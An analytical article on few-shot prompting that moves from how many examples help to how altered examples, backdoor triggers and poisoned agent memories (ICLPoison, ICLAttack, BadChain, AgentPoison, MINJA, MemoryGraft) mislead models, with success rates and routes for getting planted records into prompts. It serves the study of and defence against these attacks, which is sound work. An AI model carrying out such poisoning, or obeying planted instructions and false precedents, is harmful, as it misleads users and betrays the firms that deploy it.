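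Tang's own results were more mixed. The researchers gave seven models up to 160 examples and asked them to separate functional requirements (what a program must do) from non-functional ones (how fast, secure or easy to use it must be). On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, while Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse from the start.

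The pattern changed when the models had to choose among 12 categories instead of two. The two GPT models no longer declined much, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples, but both Llama models and Gemma fell sharply. Models have more to learn from the examples when there are 12 categories, so those that can handle a long prompt have more to gain. The best number of examples depends on both the task and the model, so developers have to find it by testing. The slow declines were measured on a single split of the data into examples and test questions, so some could be noise, though the sharp drops in small models are less likely to be.

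A result from Tang and colleagues bears on how well examples can teach a convention that conflicts with what a model learned in training. The 12 categories followed an old version of an international standard for software quality, and GPT-4o scored 76% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels. After they relabelled the data to match the current version, it scored 90.5%. They suggest that GPT-4o was trained mostly on recent material, so the old labels conflicted with what it had learned. That is plausible, but relabelling also cut the categories from 12 to 9, which makes the task easier for any model, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 92% with the old labels.

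### Do strong models still need worked examples?

For problems that take several steps, developers often use examples that show the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still helps on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MATH, a harder set of maths problems. They tested models including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

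On GSM8K, models did better with no examples than with any of the standard sets once the researchers had the scoring software read the number in the box where the prompt told models to put their final answer. The software had originally taken the last number in each response as the answer, and without examples, models often boxed their answers in a way that it misread. Examples raised scores under that method, but they had mostly taught models to end a response in the way the software expected.

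Cheng and colleagues checked this under the original scoring by blanking out parts of the examples. Accuracy fell when they blanked out the question, and fell further when they also removed the reasoning. An example reduced to "So the answer is ..." still helped somewhat, but the benefit disappeared when they removed that phrase too.

With the corrected scoring, the stronger models mostly did no better with eight examples than with none, and sometimes did worse, across seven ways of choosing the examples. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the content. Examples written by more capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, worked better than ordinary ones and occasionally better than none, but the gains were small. Older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, still benefited considerably from examples.

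Better formatting is still useful because deployed applications often pass a model's output to other software. But developers now have other ways to get it. Anthropic recommends a feature called structured outputs, which restricts a response to a format the developer defines, and suggests giving the model a fixed list of allowed labels for classification. The router could limit answers to its four team names this way, without any examples.

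However, a list of team names doesn't show which tickets go to which team. Even a capable model needs a rule or an example to know that a particular firm sends refund requests to Returns and not to Billing. It can solve a maths problem without that kind of information, so the maths results shouldn't be generalised too far. The gains in the CHESS experiment are consistent with this, because the right query depends on how a particular company has set up its tables.

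### Correct examples that make answers worse

An example can describe the firm's convention accurately and still do harm. Qiu and colleagues make the point precise by separating an example's correctness from its utility:

```
correctness:  the example's output is the one the task assigns to its input
utility:      error rate without the example − error rate with it
```

Suppose the router misfiles 12% of new tickets with three examples in the prompt. If adding a fourth lowers the error rate to 9%, that example's utility is 3 percentage points. If the error rate rises to 14% instead, its utility is −2 points, even if staff sent the ticket in that example to the right team. Unlike its correctness, an example's utility depends on the other examples and on the tickets that come in.

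Qiu and colleagues showed that correct examples can still lower a model's accuracy. They gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled positive or negative, then rewrote some of the sentences and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say ...", and its label changed from positive to negative. When they rewrote all 32, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and that of Llama-2-7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, even though every example was still correct. Some models did worse than with no examples.

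The researchers think that so many negated sentences make reversal look like part of the rule, so the model also applies it to sentences without a negation. A control experiment supports this explanation. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy much less, so the original drop wasn't simply a failure to follow the task. The rewritten sentences barely affected the largest models in two recent families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but smaller models in those families still lost accuracy.

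Choosing examples by their similarity to the input wouldn't reliably keep out harmful ones, because similarity doesn't measure how useful an example is. In the sentiment data, the rewritten sentences stayed so close to the originals that TF-IDF's eight best matches overlapped by about 88%.

The same paper offers some of the most recent evidence on whether ordinary, unaltered examples help. The models solved logic puzzles with either no examples or eight worked ones:

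| Model | Medium: none | Medium: eight | Hard: none | Hard: eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 72.9% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.3% | 87.2% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5% | 85.2% | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 86.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

The older and smaller models gained up to 20 points from examples. The newer ones scored much higher without examples and gained at most 5 points, and two of them did slightly worse with examples on the hard puzzles. Some of the gains may come from format, as in Cheng's maths tests. When Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to all eight examples and shuffled the statements, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 51.9% on the hard puzzles, just below its score with no examples. The strongest recent models lost no more than about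 2%. All of these models have openly available weights, and none of the experiments covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2. The trend suggests that those models would gain little on general reasoning, but we can't infer from it how much they would gain on a firm's private conventions.

The order of the examples can matter as much as their content. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could drop a model's performance from near the best known result to random guessing. According to a summary by Tang and colleagues, adding more examples raised accuracy but did little to reduce this variation, although larger models varied less.

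Qiu et al. found that the effect of an example's position depends on the model, whereas some of the experiments on wrong labels suggested that the last examples always count most. They rewrote 24 of the 32 sentiment examples and varied where these appeared. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 77.6% with the rewritten examples at the end and 81.1% with them at the beginning, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 97.1% with them at the end and 83.4% at the beginning. Qwen2.5-3B also did worse with them at the beginning. A developer who finds the best order for one model may therefore have to search again when switching to another.

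### What the developers of models recommend

The three big model developers give different advice, though the differences are smaller than they look. Anthropic's figure of three to five examples appears in a version of its guide that covers Claude Fable 5. A later version, which also covers Claude Opus 5.5, still recommends "a few well-crafted examples". An older Anthropic page included the stronger advice "More examples = better performance", which the Fable 5 version omits. Anthropic wants the examples to resemble real inputs but vary enough that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. Qiu's negated sentences illustrate this problem.

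Google is the most enthusiastic about examples. Its guide for Gemini models, *Prompt design strategies*, says "We recommend to always include few-shot examples in your prompts" and adds that developers can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud, however, advises keeping the instructions, and its introduction to prompt design lists examples as optional. Both the Gemini guide and Google Cloud warn that a model given too many examples may "overfit", or imitate them too closely.

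OpenAI now recommends shorter prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because earlier models needed more help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to remove repeated instructions and examples. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional, and they don't isolate the effect of removing examples, because the prompts could also differ in their instructions and tool descriptions.

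The same guide tells developers to keep examples "when they encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". The router's examples could do both. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains no advice about few-shot examples, but its general guide still suggests using "a handful". So OpenAI still supports using examples, as long as each one has a reason to be there.

Anthropic and Google give no measurements to support their advice on how many examples to use. The most useful recommendation is probably OpenAI's procedure for shortening a prompt, in which the developer starts with a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions, examples or tools, and reruns the same tests. Removing examples this way measures their utility, in Qiu's sense, on the developer's own model and data.

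### What examples cost

Developers pay for each token in a prompt, so examples add to the cost of every request. Google estimates that a token is about four characters. The router's four short examples total about 260 characters, or 65 tokens, but real support mail is longer. If an average example takes 400 characters, four of them add about 400 tokens, and the 160 that Tang and colleagues tried would add 16,000. For a router that handles 10,000 tickets a day, four examples would add 4 million tokens daily, and 160 examples would add 160 million.

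Prompt caching can reduce the cost of including examples. The model's host saves its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with exactly the same text. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text in the cache and a discounted rate to read it again. If reading costs less than three-quarters of the normal rate, caching a set of examples saves money by the second time the application uses them. If no later request reuses them, the developer pays 25% extra, so GPT-5.6 lets developers mark which part of the prompt to cache.

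Caching favours fixed examples, because retrieved ones usually change with each ticket and the cache can't cover anything after the first difference between two prompts. The router can still cache its instruction, which comes before the examples, but the examples are billed at the full rate. From GPT-6.2 onwards, one of OpenAI's interfaces places text from its separate "instructions" field after the user's input. A developer who keeps fixed examples in that field has to move them to a message at the start of the prompt to cache them.

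Even with caching, a very long list of examples can cost more than a few retrieved ones. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal rate, 160 fixed examples of 100 tokens each would cost as much as 1,600 ordinary tokens, four times as much as four retrieved examples. But retrieval creates a privacy risk, because it fills the prompt with the stored records most like the user's message. A firm whose customers make the same dozen complaints could reasonably use a dozen fixed examples, which its staff can read and its software can cache. A firm with hundreds of kinds of complaint will probably need retrieval, and then nobody reviews the particular set of examples that goes into each prompt.

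## Can a few altered examples change the application's answers?

Suppose an attacker has altered some of the examples that the ticket router puts in its prompts. In experiments on real models, small changes to the examples have sometimes had a large effect, even though Bayes' rule suggests that one bad example among several good ones should hardly matter.

### One bad ticket among four

Imagine that all four tickets in a prompt complain about double charges. Three carry the right label, Billing, and the attacker has labelled the fourth Returns. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the usual convention, and each example multiplies or divides them by nine:

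```
9 (prior) × 9 × 9 × 9 (three good examples) ÷ 9 (one bad example) = 729
```

With one bad label out of four, the odds favor the usual convention by 729 to 1, and an ideal reasoner would answer "Returns" 10.1% of the time. With all four labels right, it would do so 10.0% of the time, because the usual convention sends one double charge in ten to Returns. Two bad labels bring the odds back to 9 to 1. The attacker needs three to make the unusual convention more likely than the usual one.

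Changing a ticket's wording would affect an ideal reasoner even less. A misspelled complaint about a double charge is still about a double charge, so the reasoner would count it as another good example.

Real models, however, don't weigh examples equally. They often give more weight to the last ones, and *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* reports a strong bias of this kind in safety-trained models too. They may also favour examples that resemble the new input. Liu, Long and colleagues (2024) found that the answers of four models followed the labels of retrieved examples. If the bad ticket counted as much as four ordinary ones, because it came last or closely matched the new complaint, the calculation would become 9 × 729 ÷ 6,561, which is even odds. The weight of four is invented to show how one heavily weighted example can erase a large margin.

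The influence of examples can also change abruptly. Qwen3-8B got 42% of Liu's questions right when seven of the eight examples shared a misleading label, but none right when all eight did.

The wording of the examples can also affect the answers, because a model processes the exact tokens in a prompt, not only their meaning. A synonym or misspelling that a person would ignore changes the model's internal calculations, and an attacker can search for the changes with the largest effect. Most of the attacks below work this way and leave the labels correct. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, force a particular answer, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature.

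### Lowering accuracy in general

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, made small changes to the words and spelling of the example inputs but left the labels and the user's question unchanged. Their attacker knows the question in advance and can see the score the model gives each possible answer, but can't see inside the model. In one test, the question was a short biography of an English footballer. LLaMA-7B changed its answer from "Athlete" to "Artist" after small changes to examples about topics like a Romanian river and a rock band's record.

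The researchers tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, which are now mainly of historical interest. They measured the attack success rate, which here means the share of previously correct answers that the attack made wrong. When LLaMA-7B sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, the rate rose from 59% with one example in the prompt to 98% with eight. On film reviews, it rose from 42% to 56%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that using more examples makes a model less robust, but their attacker could alter every example, so a longer prompt also gave the attacker more text to change. The experiment doesn't show that a fixed number of altered examples does more harm in a longer prompt.

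Someone who tampers with the router's store won't know which ticket comes next, so the researchers looked for changes that worked across 15 sample questions and then tried them on new ones. With eight examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 22% on the encyclopedia entries and from 94% to 55% on the film reviews. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 64% to 58%, although the attack tailored to each question had succeeded every time, so an attack can be much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the question in advance.

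*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a less well-informed attacker, who can alter part of the example store but doesn't know the model, the users' questions, or how many examples go into a prompt. The attacker therefore uses an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, as a stand-in and looks for the changes that most disturb its internal state just after the examples. (Hendel and colleagues found their task vectors in the same place.) The method, ICLPoison, changes at most five words or characters in each example, or adds at most five tokens, and keeps the label.

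In the main tests, the researchers altered every example in the store and drew five at random for each prompt. The tasks were to classify film reviews, lines of poetry, tweets, news stories and the grammar of sentences. Averaged over all five, accuracy was:

| Model | Unaltered examples | Random labels | Some words replaced by synonyms, labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.3% | 57.9% | 15.5% |
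| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0% | 74.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% |

Llama2-7B's score of 18.5% on the film reviews after the synonym changes is hard to interpret. The reviews have only two possible labels, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Either the changes somehow reversed the model's answers, or it often wrote something other than an allowed label and He and colleagues counted that as an error. They don't say which happened.

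The two OpenAI models, also outdated now, lost less, 11 to 13 points on average. This may be partly because the researchers designed the changes on Llama2-7B. But GPT-4 also seems to have been harder to mislead, since other open models still lost more than 30 points on the film reviews with examples designed on Llama2-7B, whereas GPT-4 lost about 14 with the synonym changes.

An attacker would rarely control a whole store. When the researchers altered a tenth of the film reviews, Llama2-7B lost just over 7 points, and with a fifth altered it lost 15. All the labels were still correct, so an ideal reasoner would have lost nothing. If a tenth of the store is altered and the software draws five examples at random, about 41% of prompts will contain at least one altered example, and four-fifths of those will contain exactly one. If the 7-point loss comes entirely from those 41% of prompts, the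 loss on them averages about 17 points. This estimate is rough, but it is probably the closest these experiments come to showing the effect of a single bad ticket.

### Forcing a chosen answer

A fraudster might want the router to send every complaint to a team that pays refunds quickly, and may not care how accurate it is overall. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, tested an attack of this kind on film reviews. They kept the examples' labels correct but added a few words to the end of each example's input, chosen to make the model label every new review positive. Their attacker is the model's publisher, who has full access to its weights and can calculate how each possible addition affects the output.

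The newest model they tested on this task was Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of negative reviews that it labelled correctly, before and after the attack, on two sets of reviews:

| Examples in the prompt (all altered) | First set: before | First set: after | Second set: before | Second set: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 73.4% | 91.9% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 8.2% | 95.7% | 33.8% |
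| 8 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 0.0% |

Altering two examples had fairly little effect, while altering eight gave the attacker complete control. Older models failed after fewer alterations. On the first set, OPT-6.7B labelled no negative reviews correctly after only two. The added words also worked when the researchers attached them to different examples, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly which examples an application uses.

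The same method weakened safety training. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with about 2% of harmful requests. Four examples of a model complying with such requests made no difference, but adding the attacker's words raised the figure to 62%. That figure is probably too high because Zhou and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, and a model can give a useless answer without refusing.

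More recent work puts tighter limits on the attacker. *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) caps the total change the attacker can make to the examples, and allots more of it to the examples that influence the answer most. The attacker can change up to three tokens in each example, must keep the labels, and must alter the examples one by one without seeing later ones.

With 12 examples, this attack succeeded on film reviews 53% of the time against OPT-1.3B and 42% against OPT-30B. Splitting the same budget equally lowered these rates to 42% and 32%. An attacker who could alter all the examples together reached 75% and 62%, so having to work in sequence clearly made the attack less effective. The attack also relies on the order of the examples, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling them could weaken it.

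The paper describes an attacker with no access to the model's internals, but the method needs gradients, which an attacker can only compute on a model whose weights are available. Chu and colleagues also report success rates of 93% to 99% in a separate test with three changed tokens per example. These rates are far above the main results, and it is unclear why. The OPT models date from 2022. Chu and colleagues also tried their altered examples on DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and describe the success rate as similar, but they give no figure in the main text.

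### Planting a backdoor

An application with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a particular feature, such as a certain sentence, so its owner may see no drop in accuracy. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that a backdoor doesn't require wrong labels. Their method, ICLAttack, adds the feature to four to six of the roughly 10 to 12 examples in a prompt, choosing only examples that already have the answer the attacker wants.

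In the router, this could mean that most of the Returns tickets in a prompt contain the same irrelevant remark and no other tickets do. Each label is correct, but the tickets now fit two rules, one that sends refund requests to Returns and another that sends any ticket with the remark there. If a customer then includes the remark in a billing complaint, the model may send the complaint to Returns. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that, even without an attacker, correct examples can teach a model the wrong pattern.

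Against the OPT models, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on average across film reviews, news stories and offensive tweets. It also succeeded 87% of the time on film reviews against Falcon-180B, the largest model tested, and Falcon's accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't fall. In three OPT models, the feature changed only 1% to 3% of answers when the examples were clean, so nearly all of its effect must have come from the altered examples.

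The backdoor was also fragile. When Zhao and colleagues moved the feature elsewhere in the texts, the success rate on OPT-6.7B dropped from almost 100% to 36% or 20%, depending on the position.

Another version of the attack changes the words that connect each input to its label, both in some of the examples and after the user's own text, so the user doesn't have to include anything unusual. This succeeded 81% of the time on Falcon-180B, but it requires control over the layout of the prompt. Someone with that much control could usually rewrite the application's instructions, which would be simpler.

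Zhao and colleagues also report a 93% success rate against GPT-4 on a summarising task. They changed the outputs in the examples and added biased instructions in that test, so the result is weak evidence about examples with correct outputs.

Later research has turned to examples that include written reasoning. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes BadChain, an attack by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that inserts a false step into the worked reasoning. The model then repeats that step whenever the attacker's chosen feature appears. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which proposes a defence, still treats this as a threat and assumes that the attacker can put one or more such examples into the prompt.

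According to *Rethinking Reasoning*, models that reason better are more susceptible to BadChain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding for backdoors in general. GPT-4 resists ICLPoison even though it is a strong model, perhaps because the two attacks work differently. A strong model can probably understand an example that contains an odd synonym, but it may also be better at noticing and following a consistent pattern, such as a backdoor.

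The number of altered records also matters for agents that turn records of their own successful tasks into reusable skills. In *SkillPoison* (2026), raising the number of altered records from 5 to 15 increased the attack's success and lowered accuracy in all six combinations of task and skill-building method. All of these records had passed a check that the task had succeeded.

### Wrong labels and altered inputs

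A wrong label is often easy to spot. If "I was charged twice for my order" is labeled "Returns" in the store of examples, anyone who knows how the firm labels tickets can see the mistake. Software can also find it by comparing each ticket's label with those of the most similar tickets.

Altered inputs pass both checks because the label is the one a careful employee would choose. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) finds the same distinction in attacks on training data, and describes attacks that keep labels correct as generally subtler and harder to detect. Human annotators read 100 successful attacks by Wang and colleagues in each test setting and judged 88% to 96% of them coherent, grammatical and fluent.

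Additions that are harder to detect can still be noticed. Zhou and colleagues report that theirs barely raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, but Chu and colleagues call the same additions easy to detect. A sentence repeated in half a dozen examples would also stand out to someone who read the examples together, though perhaps not to someone who approved them one at a time over several months.

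In the ICLPoison results, altered inputs also did more damage than wrong labels. But the comparison favors altered inputs, because the researchers searched for the most harmful changes to the inputs but picked the labels at random, which left many of them correct by chance. An attacker could make every label wrong in the same way. The flipped labels that Wei and colleagues tested lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy far more than any ICLPoison attack lowered that of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

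Changing labels also takes no technical skill. A support worker who can correct a ticket can mislabel one, while finding damaging synonyms requires a model to search with and time to run the search. Changing labels is therefore the easier attack, but a firm also has a better chance of catching it.

### How well do the results apply to real applications?

In most of these experiments, the attacker has more knowledge or access than an outsider could expect. Wang and colleagues' strongest results require the attacker to know the user's question, Zhou and colleagues' attacker has the model's weights, and Zhao and colleagues' attacker controls the whole set of examples. The researchers also usually altered all or nearly half of the examples in a prompt. Someone who has slipped a few tickets into a store of 1,000 is in a much weaker position. The ICLPoison result with a tenth of the store altered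 is a better guide to what that person could do, though even a tenth would be 100 tickets.

The choice of models also makes the success rates above unreliable as estimates for current commercial models. Apart from the tests on OpenAI's models and the brief one on DeepSeek-V3, the main attacks use open models from 2024 or earlier, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Current commercial models could be much harder to mislead or, in the case of backdoors, possibly easier. The largest recent open models mostly withstood the misleading examples that Qiu and colleagues gave them, which is some reason to expect resistance, but the researchers weren't searching for the most damaging changes, as an attacker would.

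Nearly all the tasks involve choosing a label from a short list, as the router does. They don't show how altered examples would affect a system that writes database queries or an agent that takes many steps. Such systems can fail in more ways, but they can also run a query and get an error, which a classifier can't.

The experiments may understate the danger. They used fixed or randomly drawn examples, but the router would put an altered ticket mainly into prompts about similar complaints, where it has the most influence.

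The benchmarks also test things models have already learned in training, such as whether a film review is favourable, rather than a firm's private conventions. The figure of 729 to 1 depended on three good tickets about the same complaint. For a rare complaint, the store might contain only the attacker's ticket and three unrelated ones. If the model also had no prior reason to favour one team over another, the attacker's ticket would make the odds 9 to 1 in the attacker's favour, even for an ideal reasoner.

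## How could an outsider get an example into the prompt?

In most experiments on altered examples, the researchers put the examples into the prompt themselves. A real attacker has to find a way to insert them, and how hard that is depends on where the application gets its examples.

### From a support form to someone else's prompt

Suppose the firm behind the ticket router wants its store to grow without extra work. When support staff close a ticket, the software treats its final team as the approved answer and adds the ticket to the store, whether or not anyone has corrected the router's choice. A stranger's ticket can then reach another customer's prompt in five steps:

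1. Someone submits the ticket through a tenant's support form. The router picks a team, and a support worker deals with the complaint.
2. The software saves the text and the final team as a new example.
3. The software indexes the example by computing its embedding.
4. When a similar ticket arrives, perhaps at a different tenant, the software retrieves the example and puts it in the prompt.
5. The model imitates it.

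In the second step, the support worker looks at the ticket only to solve one customer's problem, and nobody checks whether the router should treat future tickets the same way. A worker in a hurry may also answer a misrouted ticket without moving it, which the software would count as approval. The later steps won't catch the mistake, because the search only measures similarity and the model can't identify who wrote an example.

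The same gap exists in the memories of AI agents, according to Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Once the model decides to save something, the software typically stores it without any validation, and current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. (SQLGenie, with its critic agent, is a partial exception.)

Getting an example saved is only part of the attacker's job. The overall chance of success is a product:

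```
P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(imitated, if retrieved)
```

If each of the three steps works half the time, the attack succeeds one time in eight. Many studies report the steps separately, so a success rate close to 100% may apply only to the first step.

### Feedback and corrections

This route requires the least access, since a member of the public needs only the support form. The form lets them control the ticket's text but not the team it is assigned to. That is enough for attacks that alter an example's wording but keep its correct label, which the support worker will supply. To plant a wrong label, an outsider would have to write a ticket that the router sends to the wrong team and that nobody moves. A support worker at any tenant, or a fraudster who signed up as a tenant, could choose the wrong team directly.

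However, an outsider can't see the store, so they don't know which other tickets will compete with the planted one. Staff would also probably notice the hundred or so tickets needed to make up a tenth of the store. An attacker who cares about only one unusual complaint might need just a few tickets, because retrieval by similarity would select them whenever that complaint arrived.

Some applications let users approve the answers to their own requests. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping agent that saved a record only when it had carried out the request correctly, which the user could easily judge. This keeps out accidental errors, but an attacker can approve the result of their own request. Two other agents in the study, one for health records and one for general questions, saved every record because their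 users couldn't easily judge the answers.

### Shared templates and datasets

Developers can also start from prompts or examples that someone else has published. An attacker can exploit this without access to the application, but has to publish something useful enough for a developer to adopt. An example in a copied template goes into every prompt, so it doesn't have to be selected by a similarity search. But a developer will probably read a template's examples if there are only four, while few people would read a dataset of 10,000.

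*SkillJack* (2026) studies agents that turn records of past tasks into reusable skills. It lists compromised datasets and shared pools of experience among the ways a bad record could reach the agent. The attacker in that study can't edit the skills directly but doesn't need to, because the agent builds a skill from the bad record.

Some evidence suggests that people publish components designed to mislead models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description. So did 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. These are shares of the flagged components,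 so the shares of all components must be lower. The figures also concern planted instructions, so they don't show how many published few-shot examples are malicious, if any.

### A store the attacker can write to

An attacker who can write directly to the store controls both the input and the output of an example. Getting that access might take a stolen password, a dishonest employee, or a weakness at the company hosting the store.

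*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that such an attacker might need only a few records. The attack is a backdoor, in which a particular phrase in a request makes the system retrieve the planted records. The attacker must also get that phrase into a request, which would be easy in the router because anyone can submit a ticket. The researchers chose the phrase with full access to an embedding model, but it often worked with other models too.

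In one study, researchers planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 past experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 among a health-record agent's 700 past tasks. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records 81% of the time. When they did, they chose the attacker's action 59% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

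The paper also reports that 63% of requests ended in the intended harm, such as a collision, but this figure is harder to trust. In one health-record test with a Llama 3 model, AgentPoison's records filled the prompt every time and an older attack's records did so only 31% of the time, yet both attacks scored 65.6% for harm. Even without an attack, the model answered only 38% of the questions correctly, so some of the harm probably had other causes. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest.

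The health-record agent's memory started with four records, and the researchers expanded it because almost every attack they tried worked well against such a small memory. A new example store may therefore be most vulnerable in its first few weeks.

### Agents that replay their own past tasks

Dong and colleagues designed an attack, MINJA, to poison an agent's memory without write access. The attacker sends only ordinary queries, which lead the agent to produce misleading records and save them. In one test, the attacker aimed to make the agent look up the wrong patient whenever a later user asked about a particular person.

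TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives MINJA's success rates as above 95% for injection and above 70% for the attack as a whole. The MINJA paper confirms this, with averages of 98.2% and 76.8%. Its main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, as TechRadar reports. The injection rate is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the intended misleading reasoning. The overall attack rate is the share of later questions about the target for which it did so again. The overall rate ranged from 57% when the attacker swapped patients to 99% on GPT-4o when the attacker redirected shoppers to a different product.

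The conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory, which was almost empty at the start. In the patient test, the attacker's 15 queries made up 22% of the total, alongside 50 from other users and 4 initial records. More importantly, none of the other users' queries mentioned the target patient, so when someone later asked about that patient, the only closely matching records were the attacker's.

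In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried the attack on a health-record agent whose memory already contained six legitimate records, two of them about the target patient. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Memory before the attack | Attacker's queries | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
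| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attack failed for a different reason in each model. With GPT-4o-mini, the reported injection rate fell from 100% to 27%. Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to legitimate records taking the places in the prompt. With Llama, the injection rate stayed close to 100%, but the model usually followed the correct examples, roughly as expected from Bayes' rule.

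Retrieving more records helped the attacker. The memory held ten records, six legitimate and four from the attacker, so the agent in the last row was probably receiving nearly all of them with each question. If the memory were larger, fewer of the attacker's records would reach the prompt.

The study is small, covering one pair of patients and one question, with 50 versions of the attacker's wording. The agent also searched its memory by comparing spelling, and a search by meaning might rank the records differently. Still, the drop from 62% to 7% is too large to dismiss, and it came from adding only six records.

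Sunil and colleagues argue that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, where the system might hold millions of records. This is only partly convincing, because records about other patients wouldn't necessarily compete with the attacker's. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of unrelated queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapped patients, but only from 96% to 89% for swapped medications and from 99% to 98% for shopping. Together, the two studies suggest that honest records about the same subject protect an agent better than a large memory does. The router would likewise be most exposed on rare complaints.

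In both studies, the attacker talks to the agent, but an attacker can also leave a document for the agent to find. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid fake records of successful tasks in a document that looked like ordinary project notes. One fake record recommended filling in missing data with zeros and marking the result as validated. The agent's memory then held 100 genuine records and 10 fake ones. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (48%) were fake, although fakes made up 9% of the memory.

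The paper concludes that the agent went on to adopt these unsafe shortcuts, but it reports measurements only for retrieval and gives no rate for imitation, the last factor in the product. The attack also requires the agent to run code from the document, and an attacker who can make an agent run code could often do more damage directly.

A less demanding version starts with the output of a tool, such as a search result. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, models an attacker who can alter tool results but not the user's requests or the memory software. The altered result enters the session's record, the agent may save it, and later sessions may retrieve it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that text from tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often than text from users, so a developer who screens only what users type would miss the sources that more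 often cause harm.

### Planted facts and instructions

Most of the warnings about agent memory in 2026 don't concern examples. TechRadar describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which a web page contains hidden text naming a certain firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. An assistant reads the page and saves the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm. Here the assistant repeats a false claim. A planted example would instead be a made-up record of the assistant resolving an earlier cancellation by booking through the firm, and the assistant would copy that procedure.

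Dash and colleagues compared these kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. They call a made-up record of success a "false precedent". The "followed" columns count only the cases where the agent had saved the planted text.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
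| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

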